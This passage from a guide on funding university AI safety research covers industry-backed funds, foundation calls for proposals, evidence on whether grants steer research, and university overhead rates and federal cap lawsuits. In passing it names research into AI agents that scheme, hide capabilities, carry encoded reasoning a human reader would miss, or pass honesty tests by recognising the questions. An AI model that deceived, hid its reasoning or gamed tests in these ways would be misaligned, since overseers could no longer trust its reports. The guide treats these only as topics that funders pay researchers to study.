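A company can also pay into a fund that someone else runs, which puts some distance between the company and the researchers. The AI Safety Fund started this way in late 2023, with over $10 million. Its company backers were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Schmidt Sciences, two other foundations and Jaan Tallinn also contributed, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

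That announcement names 11 grantees that received more than $5 million in total, an average of at least $455,000 each. There were over 100 proposals, so at most 11% were funded. An average grant would cover the example group's direct costs for about nine months.

Four of the grantees are universities. Caltech is working on ways to detect biological threats, and Morgan State is studying how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI. The University of Illinois is testing the cyber risks of AI agents that operate computers. Toronto is studying how agents can regulate each other through sanctions. The other seven are nonprofits and companies, including Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch scheming agents.

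The fund is less independent than it was. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran it until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over, so an association of the companies that build the models now runs a fund for testing them. The Forum won't necessarily favour its members, but an applicant whose project is critical of them has reason to ask who makes the decision and who can see unpublished results. The fund is also a poor source of long-term support, because the Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent problems.

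Other pooled calls include more funders from outside the industry. Google DeepMind and Google.org, the company's charitable arm, joined Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation in a call with an August 2026 deadline. It covers the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* lists maximum awards of $300,000 or $1 million, depending on the tier. Because a public agency and two foundations are also involved, a project that mattered little to Google could still have a strong supporter.

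### Whether company money changes the research

Companies influence which topics get money. Google ran a call on AI safety and security in 2025. Its two calls in 2026 were both on quantum computing, one on algorithms and the other on the security of quantum systems, according to Research Connect's *Two Calls Launched Under the Google Academic Research Awards for 2026*. The usual maximum was again $100,000 (Opportunity Desk, 2026), so the terms hardly changed, but alignment researchers no longer had a suitable call.

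Judging by project titles, only seven of Amazon's roughly 70 recipients work directly on making AI models or agents safe and secure. Three more work on watermarking AI output or making models forget data. More than half work on cryptography or automated reasoning (using logic to prove that software behaves correctly), both of which are useful to a cloud company. Amazon also required applicants to its call for proposals on AI agents to list the AWS tools they would use.

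This evidence shows what companies choose to fund, but not whether professors change direction to win the money. Some may have sought funding for work they already planned to do. A better study would compare the later publications of applicants who narrowly won an award with those of applicants who narrowly missed one. There is no good study of this kind for AI safety.

Medicine has better evidence that company funding is associated with more favourable conclusions. In a 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by their source of funding. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that a treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach conclusions that favoured it. Standard measures of study quality didn't explain the difference.

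The comparison with AI safety is imperfect. Companies may choose to test treatments that are more likely to work, and most AI safety projects don't test a sponsor's product. The evidence from medicine is most relevant when a company pays for an evaluation of its own model, and much less relevant to a cloud company's gift for work on cryptography.

The main argument for accepting company support is that researchers need it to study the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that outsiders often struggle to do research that depends on those models and on large amounts of computing. This is a serious problem for groups studying dangerous behaviour, because a weaker model may not show it at all. Free access also lets these groups run more tests than they could otherwise afford.

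But company funding and access to models are separate. A group can use foundation money to pay for the access that ordinary customers get. It may also get access through a foundation, as Schmidt Sciences' grantees did with OpenAI's models. Accepting a company's money doesn't guarantee deeper access. OpenAI's safety fellows get credits for using its models but can't use its internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). OpenAI accepts that AI companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of research, and theorists may not need its money or its models.

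A $70,000 gift covers about 12% of the example group's direct costs. The group could turn down a second gift without losing more than one member of staff, which makes it easier to publish a result the company would not welcome. A group that depends on one company for its cash, its computing and the model it studies would lose much more if that company withdrew its support.

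## Requests for proposals and how they steer research topics

A funder that issues a request for proposals chooses which topics it will pay for. Google, for example, switched from AI safety to quantum computing. Foundations that specialise in AI safety steer research in more detail. They list the questions they want answered, mark the ones they prefer and warn applicants which kinds of proposal usually fail. Professors can either look for a call that fits their existing plans or revise the plans.

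### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) announced plans to spend about $40 million on technical work over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. The $40 million was a little less than the foundation spent on technical AI safety in all of 2024.

Staff chose the topics with help from technical advisers. They described 21 research areas in five clusters, starred eight favourites and marked three areas where proposals would have to meet a high standard.

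| Cluster | Subject | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | Finding failures in AI systems and building systems that resist them | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | When models might deceive people or hide what they can do | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | Using a model's internal workings to understand, monitor or change its behaviour | 7 | 1 | 1 |
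| Trust from first principles | Theory that predicts a model's behaviour, including rare failures | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | Conceptual work on AI risk, and new plans for aligning systems far more capable than people | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The stars were a strong sign of which research Open Philanthropy preferred. Model transparency had the most research areas, but the only one starred was applying interpretability to practical tasks, which Open Philanthropy thought had been limited so far. Professors who wanted to understand models for their own sake could still apply, but they had less encouragement than those who wanted to use that understanding to find faults.

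Open Philanthropy admitted that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", and that these weren't necessarily the most important areas. Favouring familiar areas is a reasonable way to avoid bad grants, because staff can't easily judge proposals in a field they don't know. But a strong idea could go unfunded because nobody at the foundation could recognise it. Some areas had a high bar for funding, including entirely new approaches to aligning very advanced systems, and staff advised anyone with a choice of topics to avoid those areas.

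According to the launch post, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, each area came with eligibility criteria, example projects and a list of optional extras. The roughly one hundred example projects were useful to newcomers, who might not know what a safety experiment looks like, but several groups could easily have read the same example and proposed much the same project.

### From 300 words to a grant

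Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks. It encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept the money. Those invited to continue then sent a full proposal with a research plan, timeline and budget. For a small grant, a short video call was usually the only other step. Staff aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal.

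Besides publishing a list of topics, the foundation's staff could influence projects during the application process. According to the *Request for Proposals*, the form stayed open for three months after the April deadline, mainly for applicants whom staff had told to revise and resubmit. Staff might also ask applicants to connect their work to one of the foundation's two main concerns, which were keeping control of AI agents about as capable as people and finding safety methods that would still work on far more capable systems. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a staff member says proposals often get "some creative steering and reshaping" from the person investigating them.

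Grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million. The smallest would pay the example group's postdoc for less than seven months, and the largest would cover the whole group's direct costs for more than eight years. Grants could fund computing and data, a project lasting six months to two years, a start-up package for a new professor, or a research organisation. Open Philanthropy offered general support only to organisations outside universities, so a nonprofit could win money before choosing its topics, while an established professor generally had to name a project first.

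### What the money bought

Coefficient Giving credits its request for proposals with part of the rise in its technical safety grants in 2025. It changed its approval process to make these grants faster, and other teams there have considered doing something similar. But Coefficient hasn't published how much of that year's $157 million was granted through the request, or how much of the money granted through it went to universities.

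Some individual grants are public. Huan Sun, an associate professor of computer science at Ohio State, won two grants, according to a university announcement that Granted AI copied. Redwood Research received $1.1 million to support collaborations with outside researchers on projects related to the call, according to Good Ventures. Some of those researchers may work at universities, so even a complete list of recipients wouldn't show how much academic work the call supported.

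Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* lists ten grants from June 2025. Judging by their titles, four fit the call well:

- UC Berkeley, $499,597 to study the behaviour of frontier models
- University of Maryland, $218,000 to study encoded reasoning, in which a model's written reasoning carries meanings that a human reader would miss
- Meridian, a research organisation in Cambridge, England, $244,614 for work on avoiding encoded reasoning
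- Meridian again, $396,000 to study emergent misalignment

Universities received 53% of that money. Berkeley also won $3.39 million that month for a benchmark of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, which seems a better fit for a separate Open Philanthropy call on measuring AI capabilities. If that grant came from the main call, the university share would rise to 87%, so this sample is too small to give a reliable estimate for the call as a whole.

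Encoded reasoning was one of the starred topics, and in the same month two groups won grants of similar size to study it. If they work separately, one can check the other's results. But the funder may have paid twice for the same early experiments.

### Schmidt Sciences' two calls in 2026

Schmidt Sciences organised its Science of Trustworthy AI call around a research agenda with three aims that researchers could pursue. The first was to explain why models trained to be safe still learn goals that fail in new situations, and to forecast such failures. The second was to develop better measurements, and ways to control what a model learns as well as what it says. The third was to work on overseeing systems whose answers people can't check, and on the risks from AI systems interacting with each other.

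Schmidt Sciences didn't require proposals to match a listed question exactly, but it wanted applicants to take a clear position on a few questions and study them deeply. It offered funding for one to three years, with up to $1 million in the lower tier and $1–5 million or more in the upper tier, and was most interested in ambitious proposals for the upper tier. In that tier, it gave priority to projects that were a main focus for the lead investigator, which put professors with a safety project on the side at a disadvantage.

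The foundation also listed common reasons proposals failed. Weak proposals lacked a central focus, described their methods vaguely, or didn't explain what the researchers would learn if the project failed. Others offered a new benchmark without showing that it measured the right thing. An honesty test, for example, is of little use if a model can pass by recognising the test questions, or if a good score doesn't predict honesty in ordinary use.

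Schmidt Sciences required applicants to its Science of Trustworthy AI programme to write a full proposal from the start. The University at Albany told its professors in *Schmidt Sciences- Science of Trustworthy AI* to submit everything in final form by 8 May, nine days before the foundation's own deadline. Requiring a full proposal favours groups that already have a well-developed safety project, because a professor exploring an unfamiliar topic risks far more time on one than on a 300-word form.

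Funders can also steer research after making an award. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions*, the foundation pays for large projects in yearly instalments, and later payments depend on progress towards the goals in the proposal, so a professor who finds a better question after six months would be wise to discuss it with the foundation before changing course. The same document excludes research meant to advocate a particular policy or law.

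Schmidt Sciences also manages the multi-agent call that it shares with Google DeepMind and three other funders. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* traces the theme to three papers, each from a different funder. Google DeepMind's paper is about very capable AI that emerges from a network of specialised systems. ARIA argues in its paper that agents need secure ways to make agreements without an intermediary. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns in its paper that groups of agents can collude or come into conflict in ways that tests of a single agent would miss.

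The funders want research on groups of agents that belong to different people or companies, although most groups today have a single owner. They also ask applicants to explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem, which should screen out work that a company would pay for anyway. Any of the five funders may attach its own conditions to an award, so applicants can't know all the terms in advance.

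| Call | Who chose the topics | How narrow they are | How proposals are judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Its staff, with technical advisers | 21 defined areas, with some room for other work | Staff read a short form, then investigate the best ideas |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | The foundation, in its research agenda | Three broad aims | Staff and outside reviewers use six criteria, including fit with the agenda |
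| Multi-agent call, 2026 | Five funders, inspired by three of their own papers | One theme: agents with different owners | The funders use eight criteria, including whether companies would solve the problem anyway |

Funders can also narrow a call over time. In *Research Grants 2025* (2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation gave more specific descriptions of the research it wanted and added a separate track for early-career researchers.

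### Rewriting one proposal for two calls

A professor might want to find out why AI systems fail on unfamiliar inputs, starting with an AI agent that processes a company's invoices. The researchers would vary the invoices' layout, language and print quality, count the agent's mistakes, and develop a training method that reduces them. They would then try the method on a model that reads medical scans and on a warehouse robot. A student and a postdoc would do the work over two years, at a cost of $340,000 before computing and overhead.

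In Open Philanthropy's call, the project would fit best in the starred area on jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment. Staff there wanted to find inputs that lead an agent to competently do something its developers had clearly tried to prevent, especially inputs that could turn up in everyday use. The professor would therefore look for ordinary invoices that lead the agent to pay a supplier without the approval it was told to get. Misreading a total wouldn't count, because the agent would be making a mistake rather than acting competently.

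That would require different experiments. The researchers would need to write clear rules for the agent, then determine whether an agent that broke a rule did so to finish its task or because it misunderstood the rule. They would probably have to drop the scans and the robot, since the area concerns language model agents. Without those, they could no longer ask the project's most general question, whether one method can make very different kinds of AI more reliable. They would also stop studying routine errors, which may do more harm in the near future because they are so common.

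To fit the multi-agent call, the researchers would pass the invoices between agents owned by a buyer, a supplier and a bank, and study how one agent's mistake spreads and when another agent catches it. They would have to drop the original training method or find a new argument for it, because companies already have good reason to make their own agents read invoices accurately. They would learn more about how failures spread but less about why the first agent failed.

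The lower tier of the multi-agent call is capped at $300,000, so the professor would have to cut staff time or compete in the upper tier, which is meant for more ambitious or collaborative projects.

Both versions would lead to new research. A less scrupulous professor could keep the original invoice experiments and change only the introduction, describing every mistake as "misalignment". A reviewer could catch this by asking which experiments the group would drop if a general computer science grant funded the project instead. If it would drop none, the call for proposals has mostly changed how the group describes its work.

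### Can money change what scientists study?

The best evidence comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how willing scientists are to change research direction for funding. He studied calls for proposals that set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children.

The winners might have been better scientists to begin with, so simply comparing them with the losers would be misleading. Myers got around this by using the way NIH divides its decisions. According to the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, panels organised by scientific field review the applications, which then compete for money within institutes organised mainly by disease. Two equally good proposals could have different chances of success because one went to an institute with less money that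 year.

Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, reports that scientists who won funding published more than those who lost, and that their papers were closer to the goals of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers also estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction, based on the amount each call offered, its similarity to each scientist's earlier work, and who chose to apply. He found that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change their research by 30%, which is more than NIH gives in any of its common types of grant. His earlier working paper expressed the result differently, reporting that a shift of one standard deviation, which he considered small, required four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year (Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018)).

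Scientists mostly applied to calls that were already close to their work. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that money had much less influence than similarity. Being among the 1% of scientists whose work was most similar to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, so even scientists whose work was closer to the topic than most were unlikely to apply.

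These results aren't necessarily an argument against targeted calls. Myers found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants tended to be more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost of directing their research. In the earlier working paper, Myers judged more cautiously that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were quite similar.

The $4 million figure probably overstates the cost of switching topics in AI, though no good estimate exists for computer science. A biologist who switches to a different disease may need new animals, equipment and collaborators, while a robustness researcher can often use the same computers and much of the same code. If the figure did apply, few AI safety awards would be large enough to buy a 30% change, since $4 million is nearly seven years of the example group's direct costs.

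The fading effect may be a more serious warning. Many AI safety grants last two years or less, so a professor could return to old subjects even sooner than Myers's scientists did. But a student who spends most of a PhD on AI safety may stay in the field after their supervisor leaves it, and a study that follows only the applicants would miss much of that benefit.

### Relabelled research

Myers's results don't fully distinguish new research from new vocabulary. A scientist's papers can become more similar to a call for proposals because the scientist has changed experiments, borrowed the call's language, or both. If that language disappears when the funding ends, either explanation still fits.

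No study like Myers's has yet tested whether requests for proposals move researchers into AI safety. Open Philanthropy wrote in its call that many researchers had switched into safety and done valuable work, but gave no numbers. The growth in its grants after the call shows that it found more projects worth funding, but not what the funded researchers would otherwise have done.

Researchers could easily relabel existing work as safety research. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists earlier projects on privacy in multi-agent systems, defences against prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and better benchmarks. Computer scientists have reasons to study all of these without a safety grant. The multi-agent call cites work going back to 1986, so many researchers could apply with a project close to what they already do. Work by Alignment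 Project grantees who applied familiar methods to a new problem is harder to classify, because the new problem may be the valuable part.

If half of a $40 million call went to work that would have happened anyway, the funder would spend $2 for every $1 of additional safety research. The loss would be smaller if professors used the money this freed up for new safety projects, but they might spend it on something unrelated. Schmidt Sciences' preference for projects that are a professor's main focus wouldn't solve this, since an existing project relabelled as safety research may already be the group's main work.

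A funder could test cheaply for relabelling. It could take papers its grantees wrote before and after the award, remove the titles, abstracts and introductions, and ask experts to judge from the methods and results which ones address a safety problem. If the experts saw no difference between the earlier and later papers, the grants had probably changed little except the wording. Repeating the test five years later would show whether any change in the research had lasted.

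Some weaker evidence suggests that calls can't move researchers far from their usual topics. In May 2026 the staff member at Coefficient wrote that many critical gaps in the field had attracted no good applications. The AI teams were putting more effort into recruiting people to start new projects, and had closed one of their open calls to make time for this. This fits Myers's finding that applicants stay close to what they know. But the gaps included independent auditors and a scorecard for AI companies, which few professors would want to set up anyway.

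### Directed and open calls

One argument for directed calls is that researchers compete for priority and prestige, as Myers notes, and the work that wins these isn't always what society most needs. Negative results on a safety method, for instance, could keep companies from relying on it but do little for a young professor's career. A funder that sees hundreds of proposals and talks to many groups can notice such gaps. It can also compare similar proposals more quickly than unrelated ones.

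A list of topics can go out of date quickly. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy said that AI agents failed at many tasks a human expert could finish in a day. By March 2026, Coefficient's chief executive reported that METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, was running out of tasks that were hard enough. A PhD student who chose a topic from the 2025 list may not finish until 2030, so topics that depend on the weaknesses of current models are especially risky for a thesis. A question about how training shapes a model's goals should stay relevant longer.

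Errors in a dominant funder's list of topics also affect the whole field. When Coefficient supplies most of the philanthropic money, a subject its evaluators don't know can stay neglected even if many professors could study it well. An open call lets those professors make the case for the subject themselves.

But open calls have biases of their own. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, cites studies showing that federal peer reviewers penalise innovative ideas, so a professor who is free to propose anything may still choose something safe. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked US academics how hypothetical grants would affect their research, and found that longer grants increased willingness to take risks only among those with tenure. A funder that wants bold ideas from junior researchers probably needs to do more than ask for ambitious proposals.

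Directed calls seem to work best when many researchers already work near the topic, as with adversarial machine learning. They are a poor way to attract people from distant fields, who find it hardest to switch and submit the weakest applications at first. A funder could pay for their move instead. Myers knew of no grant meant simply to help a laboratory change its focus. In AI safety, a $50,000 grant of this kind would let a postdoc spend half a year learning a new subject and running a pilot study before the professor had to commit the rest of the group.

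Funders need to keep some money outside their lists of topics to support ideas that none of them has thought of. Open Philanthropy expected to fund some proposals that fitted none of its 21 areas, though it gave priority to those that did. The same evaluators would judge both, so the problem the foundation had admitted would still apply to unfamiliar ideas. Outside reviewers for that part of the budget would help, particularly if the funder chose them for their knowledge of subjects its own staff didn't understand.

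## Budgeting for overhead

Funders advertise the total size of an award, but part of it goes to overhead. At a US university with a 60% negotiated rate, the example group could spend about $662,000 of a $1 million federal grant on direct costs. If the $1 million came from a foundation that limits overhead to 10%, the group could spend about $909,000. The university has to provide much the same offices, networks and accountants in both cases.

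### How a US university sets its rate

Overhead covers shared costs such as utilities, libraries and research administration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research* (2026). An AI safety group also needs staff to check its grant agreements, run its payroll and bill the funder. US universities spent about $118 billion on research in the 2024 fiscal year, about 22% of it on indirect costs.

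To work out its rate, a university divides the shared costs of its research by the modified total direct costs of that research. A university with $120 million in shared costs and $200 million in modified total direct costs would propose a rate of 60%. It sends the proposal, with its audited accounts, to the health or defence department, whichever has given it more money over the past three years. Officials check the figures, reject any costs that the rules don't allow and negotiate the final rate, which usually lasts two to four years. Other federal agencies must normally accept it. No public database lists these rates, but most reportedly fall between 30% and 70%, and the median in 2024 was about 56%.

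The rate has two parts, one for facilities and one for administration. In 1991, after congressional investigations led to allegations that several universities had overcharged the government, the White House budget office capped the administrative part at 26% of the base. A 60% rate therefore includes at least 34 percentage points for facilities. For the example group, this is at least $173,400 a year for facilities and at most $132,600 for administration.

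AI safety researchers mostly need desks and computers, while chemists need expensive laboratories. A university generally charges both groups the same overhead rate for research on campus, so the AI safety group probably pays more toward buildings than its own space costs.

### Why the base matters

Overhead depends on both the rate and the base it applies to. The federal base excludes tuition, equipment, rent, fellowships and the part of each subaward above $50,000. (Some university guides, including Wake Forest's, still give the older figure of $25,000.) The example group has $600,000 in direct costs, of which $90,000 is tuition, so its federal base is $510,000.

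| Overhead rule | Overhead on the example group | Total cost | Left for direct costs from $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the federal base | $306,000 | $906,000 | $662,000 |
| 20% of the federal base | $102,000 | $702,000 | $855,000 |
| 15% of the federal base | $76,500 | $676,500 | $887,000 |
| 10% of the total grant | $66,700 | $666,700 | $900,000 |
| 10% of all direct costs | $60,000 | $660,000 | $909,000 |
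| 10% of salaries and benefits | $43,000 | $643,000 | $933,000 |

The table's last column is the award divided by one plus overhead as a share of direct costs. At the 60% rate, overhead is $306,000 on $600,000 of direct costs, or 51%, so a $1 million award leaves the group $1 million divided by 1.51, or about $662,000, to spend. Professors often mistakenly subtract 60% from the award, which would leave only $400,000.

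The 15% rate would cost the example group only $16,500 more a year than the foundation's 10% rate, because the 15% rate doesn't apply to tuition. For a group with no students and no equipment, the difference would be the full five percentage points.

The federal base also affects how a group buys computing. If the example group spends its $80,000 computing budget on cloud services, a 60% rate can add $48,000 in overhead, unless the university exempts cloud computing. If it buys servers that count as equipment, it pays no overhead on them. The servers may still be the worse choice, since the group would have to maintain them and replace them when they became too slow.

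### What foundations allow

Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' overhead to 10% of total direct costs. A grant with $100 of direct costs can therefore include $10 of overhead, for a total of $110. This means overhead can be at most one-eleventh of the whole grant, or about $90,900 of a $1 million grant.

Coefficient also bars the main grantee from charging overhead on money it passes to another organisation. Suppose the example group's $600,000 included $200,000 for a partner at another university. Its own university could charge no more than $40,000, or 10% of the other $400,000. On a federal grant, the university could apply its 60% rate to the first $50,000 of the partner's money and collect $30,000 in overhead on the subaward. A professor who plans to share a Coefficient grant with several partners should warn the research office, because each subaward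 takes staff time but brings in no overhead.

Schmidt Sciences required indirect costs "at or below 10%" in its 2026 call on trustworthy AI but didn't specify 10% of what. At 10%, the example group's overhead would be $51,000 on the federal base or $66,700 on the total grant. Schmidt Futures, another of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisations, used the total grant, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Foundation Indirect Cost Policies* (2023), but Schmidt Sciences may use a different base.

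The Carnegie Mellon list covers about 80 funders in many fields. Roughly 25 of them pay no overhead, and only two list a figure above 20%. The MacArthur Foundation pays 29% of project costs. The Simons Foundation, a large funder of mathematics and basic science, pays 20% on a base much like the federal one. Others pay 10%, calculated only on salaries and benefits. The main AI safety foundations are fairly typical by these standards.

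### Who pays the difference

For the example group, overhead at the negotiated rate is $246,000 a year more than Coefficient's limit allows. The university can accept the loss, refuse the grant or try to recover some of the money in other ways.

If the university accepts, the research office waives part of its usual rate. It is more likely to do so when the foundation publishes a limit that applies to every university, because then nobody has negotiated a lower rate for a single project. A company that asks for the same discount on a research contract has a weaker case. Carnegie Mellon's foundation relations staff keep their list so that professors can budget correctly, and they ask to hear when a programme officer quotes a different figure. They warn that many foundations are inconsistent, even from one grant to the next. A professor who hears an unusual rate on a call should get it in writing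 before submitting a budget.

A university could also agree only if someone else covers part of the gap. If it insisted on 25% of direct costs and the foundation paid 10%, the department or the professor would have to find another $90,000 a year, which is the cost of the example group's postdoc. Professors should ask about this before they apply, because if the university refuses after the foundation has approved the grant, that can damage a relationship that took years to build.

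Some universities recover money through tuition. Stanford charges more tuition on reduced-overhead grants, and these higher charges would make up about 18% of the example group's gap. A gift with a 5% fee would leave the group with more money than a grant under Coefficient's rule, but a funder that wants specified work and a detailed budget can't simply call its grant a gift.

The most useful option is often to move costs into the project's own budget. Coefficient defines indirect costs as expenses that a university can't tie to a specific project, so an administrator who works only for the group should count as a direct cost. If the group adds $50,000 for a part-time administrator, its direct costs rise from $600,000 to $650,000 and the overhead limit rises from $60,000 to $65,000. The funder then pays $115,000 for administration and shared services instead of $60,000, without exceeding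 its 10% limit. In the same proportions, a $1 million grant would leave about $839,000 for the group's original budget.

Funders differ on what overhead they will pay for. Neither the Heinz Endowments nor the Grable Foundation pays percentage charges for overhead, but Grable will consider specific administrative expenses if the applicant justifies them. Rent can work the same way if a group has its own office and a separate bill. The university must not charge a cost directly to a project and also include it in that project's overhead. Federal rules also require universities to treat similar costs consistently, so a professor can't move ordinary department staff into a federal grant's budget just because it is convenient.

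### Do caps put more money into research?

NIH defended its 15% cap on overhead in 2025 by arguing that most foundations pay much less overhead than the government does, and that universities readily accept their grants. If that shows universities can manage on 10–15%, the government is overpaying.

For a single grant, the first part of the funders' case is right. Under a 10% limit, the example group gets about $247,000 (37%) more from every $1 million than it would at a 60% rate. With the limit, a foundation that gave universities $10 million could support about four more such groups for a year.

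Those groups still need offices and administrators. If the university pays for these with money it would have spent on another cause, such as teaching, the foundation gains at the expense of that cause. If the money would have gone to start-up packages or tuition support for AI safety researchers, the foundation gains less, because the field it funds loses that support.

Universities do accept low rates, as the Carnegie Mellon list suggests, but they can afford to lose money on only some of their grants. Imagine a university with 100 groups like the example, each of which really costs it $306,000 in shared services. If ten of the groups have foundation grants at 10%, the university must cover about $2.5 million a year itself. If all 100 do, it must cover nearly $25 million. Foundations also seldom hear about professors whose universities discouraged them from applying, so low rates seem more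 widely accepted to them than they are.

The universities' main evidence is that they recovered only about 71% of their indirect research costs between 2010 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. At that rate, they would have paid about $7.6 billion of their $26.2 billion in indirect costs for 2024 themselves. This supports their claim that other income subsidises research, but it doesn't show how much of the subsidy goes to foundation grants, because the shortfall also includes administrative costs above the 26% limit. The universities report these figures themselves, in a survey that lists unrecovered costs as a known source of error.

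The overhead that NIH pays has stayed at 38–40% of direct costs since the 1980s, even though the median negotiated rate has risen from 43% to about 56%. That may still be too high. Critics say generous reimbursement gives universities little reason to economise, and may encourage them to put up more buildings than research needs.

The cost of hosting an AI safety group probably lies between the two sides' figures. Suppose the group's six people need office space worth $10,000 each, and its administration costs the full 26% of the base. The university would then spend about $193,000 a year on the group, well below the $306,000 it would charge the government but more than three times what Coefficient would pay. Coefficient would get more research per dollar it spends because the university would add about $133,000 a year, so this gain isn't evidence that hosting the group costs only 10%.

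Low foundation rates could also reduce federal overhead payments. A bill in the House of Representatives, the Federal Grant Accountability Act, would limit federal overhead rates to the average that private funders allow, so each discount a foundation negotiates would help lower the federal limit.

### The fight over federal rates

Until 1965, agencies or Congress set fixed limits on overhead in federal research grants, ranging from 8% to 25%. Congress then switched to negotiated rates based on actual costs. The first Trump administration proposed a 10% cap for NIH in its budget for 2018. Congress rejected the cap, and every NIH spending law since then has forbidden the agency to change its overhead rules.

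The second Trump administration tried to impose caps without Congress. In early 2025, four agencies announced limits of 15%.

| Agency | Date announced | Grants affected | What the trial court did |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 7 February 2025 | New and existing | Blocked the cap permanently on 4 April 2025 |
| Department of Energy | 11 April 2025 | New | Blocked the cap on 15 May 2025 and later cancelled it |
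| NSF | 2 May 2025 | New | Cancelled the cap on 20 June 2025 |
| Department of Defense | 14 May 2025 | New and existing | Cancelled the cap on 10 October 2025 |

The caps on NSF and defence grants mattered most for AI safety, since those agencies pay for much of the relevant computer science. A 15% rate would have cut the overhead on the example group by $229,500 a year. The professor's direct budget would have stayed the same at first, but the university would have had good reason to raise tuition charges, cut support staff or discourage new applications.

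University associations led the lawsuits. They argued that the agencies had broken federal grant regulations and acted without proper notice or explanation. The judge in the NSF case called that agency's cap "arbitrary and capricious". *Higher Education Associations Fight Federal Cuts to Indirect Cost Rates* (2026), from the American Council on Education (ACE), one of the plaintiffs, gives the associations' account of each stage.

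The most important ruling came on 5 January 2026, when a federal appeals court upheld the decision against NIH. The law firm Venable's *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026) explains that the court found the cap violated the clause Congress had been adding to NIH's spending laws since 2018. The court also found that the cap violated the government's grant regulations, which let an agency depart from negotiated rates only for limited classes of awards, because NIH had applied it to all awards.

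The government had also argued that universities must take such disputes to the Court of Federal Claims one by one. The appeals court disagreed because the universities were challenging an agency-wide policy. A university is therefore in a stronger position to challenge a general cap than the termination of a single professor's grant.

The same month, Congress passed spending laws for 2026 that required NSF, the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense to keep applying negotiated rates as they had in the 2024 fiscal year, according to *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026), the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities' collection of the legal texts. NIH had to keep the rules it had used in 2017. Under these laws, a university can still negotiate a new rate when its old one expires.

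Universities won all four cases challenging cuts to overhead, and in April 2026 the administration let the deadline for appealing to the Supreme Court pass. But that same month it again proposed a 15% cap on NIH overhead, in its 2027 budget (APLU president Cruzado, in *APLU-AAU-ACE Prevail in All Legal Cases Challenging Cuts to Facilities & Administration*).

The uncertainty lasted longer for NSF grantees. For over a year, a university that accepted an NSF grant at its full rate couldn't be sure of keeping that rate. After the court cancelled NSF's 15% cap, NSF kept a condition in new awards that would have applied the 15% rate to the whole award if a later ruling allowed it. NSF's *Policy Notice* (2026) removed that condition from 1 September 2026.

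For the 2027 fiscal year, the stopgap law that funds the government extends the ban on changing rates only until 11 December, according to Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). The House spending committee's bills for science and energy would keep the 2024 arrangement for the full year. The Senate committee's bills would too, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, a November analysis by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group. Because both committees agree, a professor writing an NSF budget now should use the university's negotiated rate. The main risk is that Congress leaves the clause out of the next spending law.

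AIP points out that the White House budget office could still reduce overhead less directly, through the preference for lower rates in its proposed grants rule. APLU's *Summary of Uniform Guidance Issues* notes that the office has also suggested it may later ask for public comments on the negotiation system.

### The universities' alternative

Ten associations of universities and research institutes formed the Joint Associations Group in 2025 to design a replacement before the government imposed one. They published the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model that July. It would move many shared costs out of the overhead percentage and into each project's budget, where the funder could see them. A separate category would cover services for the whole institution, such as payroll.

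An AI safety group would probably look cheaper under this model. Its budget might include office space, data security and help with grant reports, but it wouldn't share the cost of a chemistry building. A laboratory with animals or dangerous materials would look more expensive. Universities would have to track these costs project by project, which could require more administrators.

The FAIR model makes overhead easier to understand, but the Congressional Research Service points out that it doesn't address what proportion of indirect costs the government should cover. A defence law passed in December 2025 lets the Department of Defense change its indirect cost rates only after developing an alternative that lowers them for every university. The FAIR model could meet that condition by relabelling indirect costs as direct ones, even if the total bill stayed the same.

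It could also make foundation caps less restrictive. If a university listed $100,000 of the example group's office space and administration as direct costs, it could still request overhead up to Coefficient's 10% limit on top of that amount. Foundations would then have to decide whether to pay for these items or write rules to exclude them.

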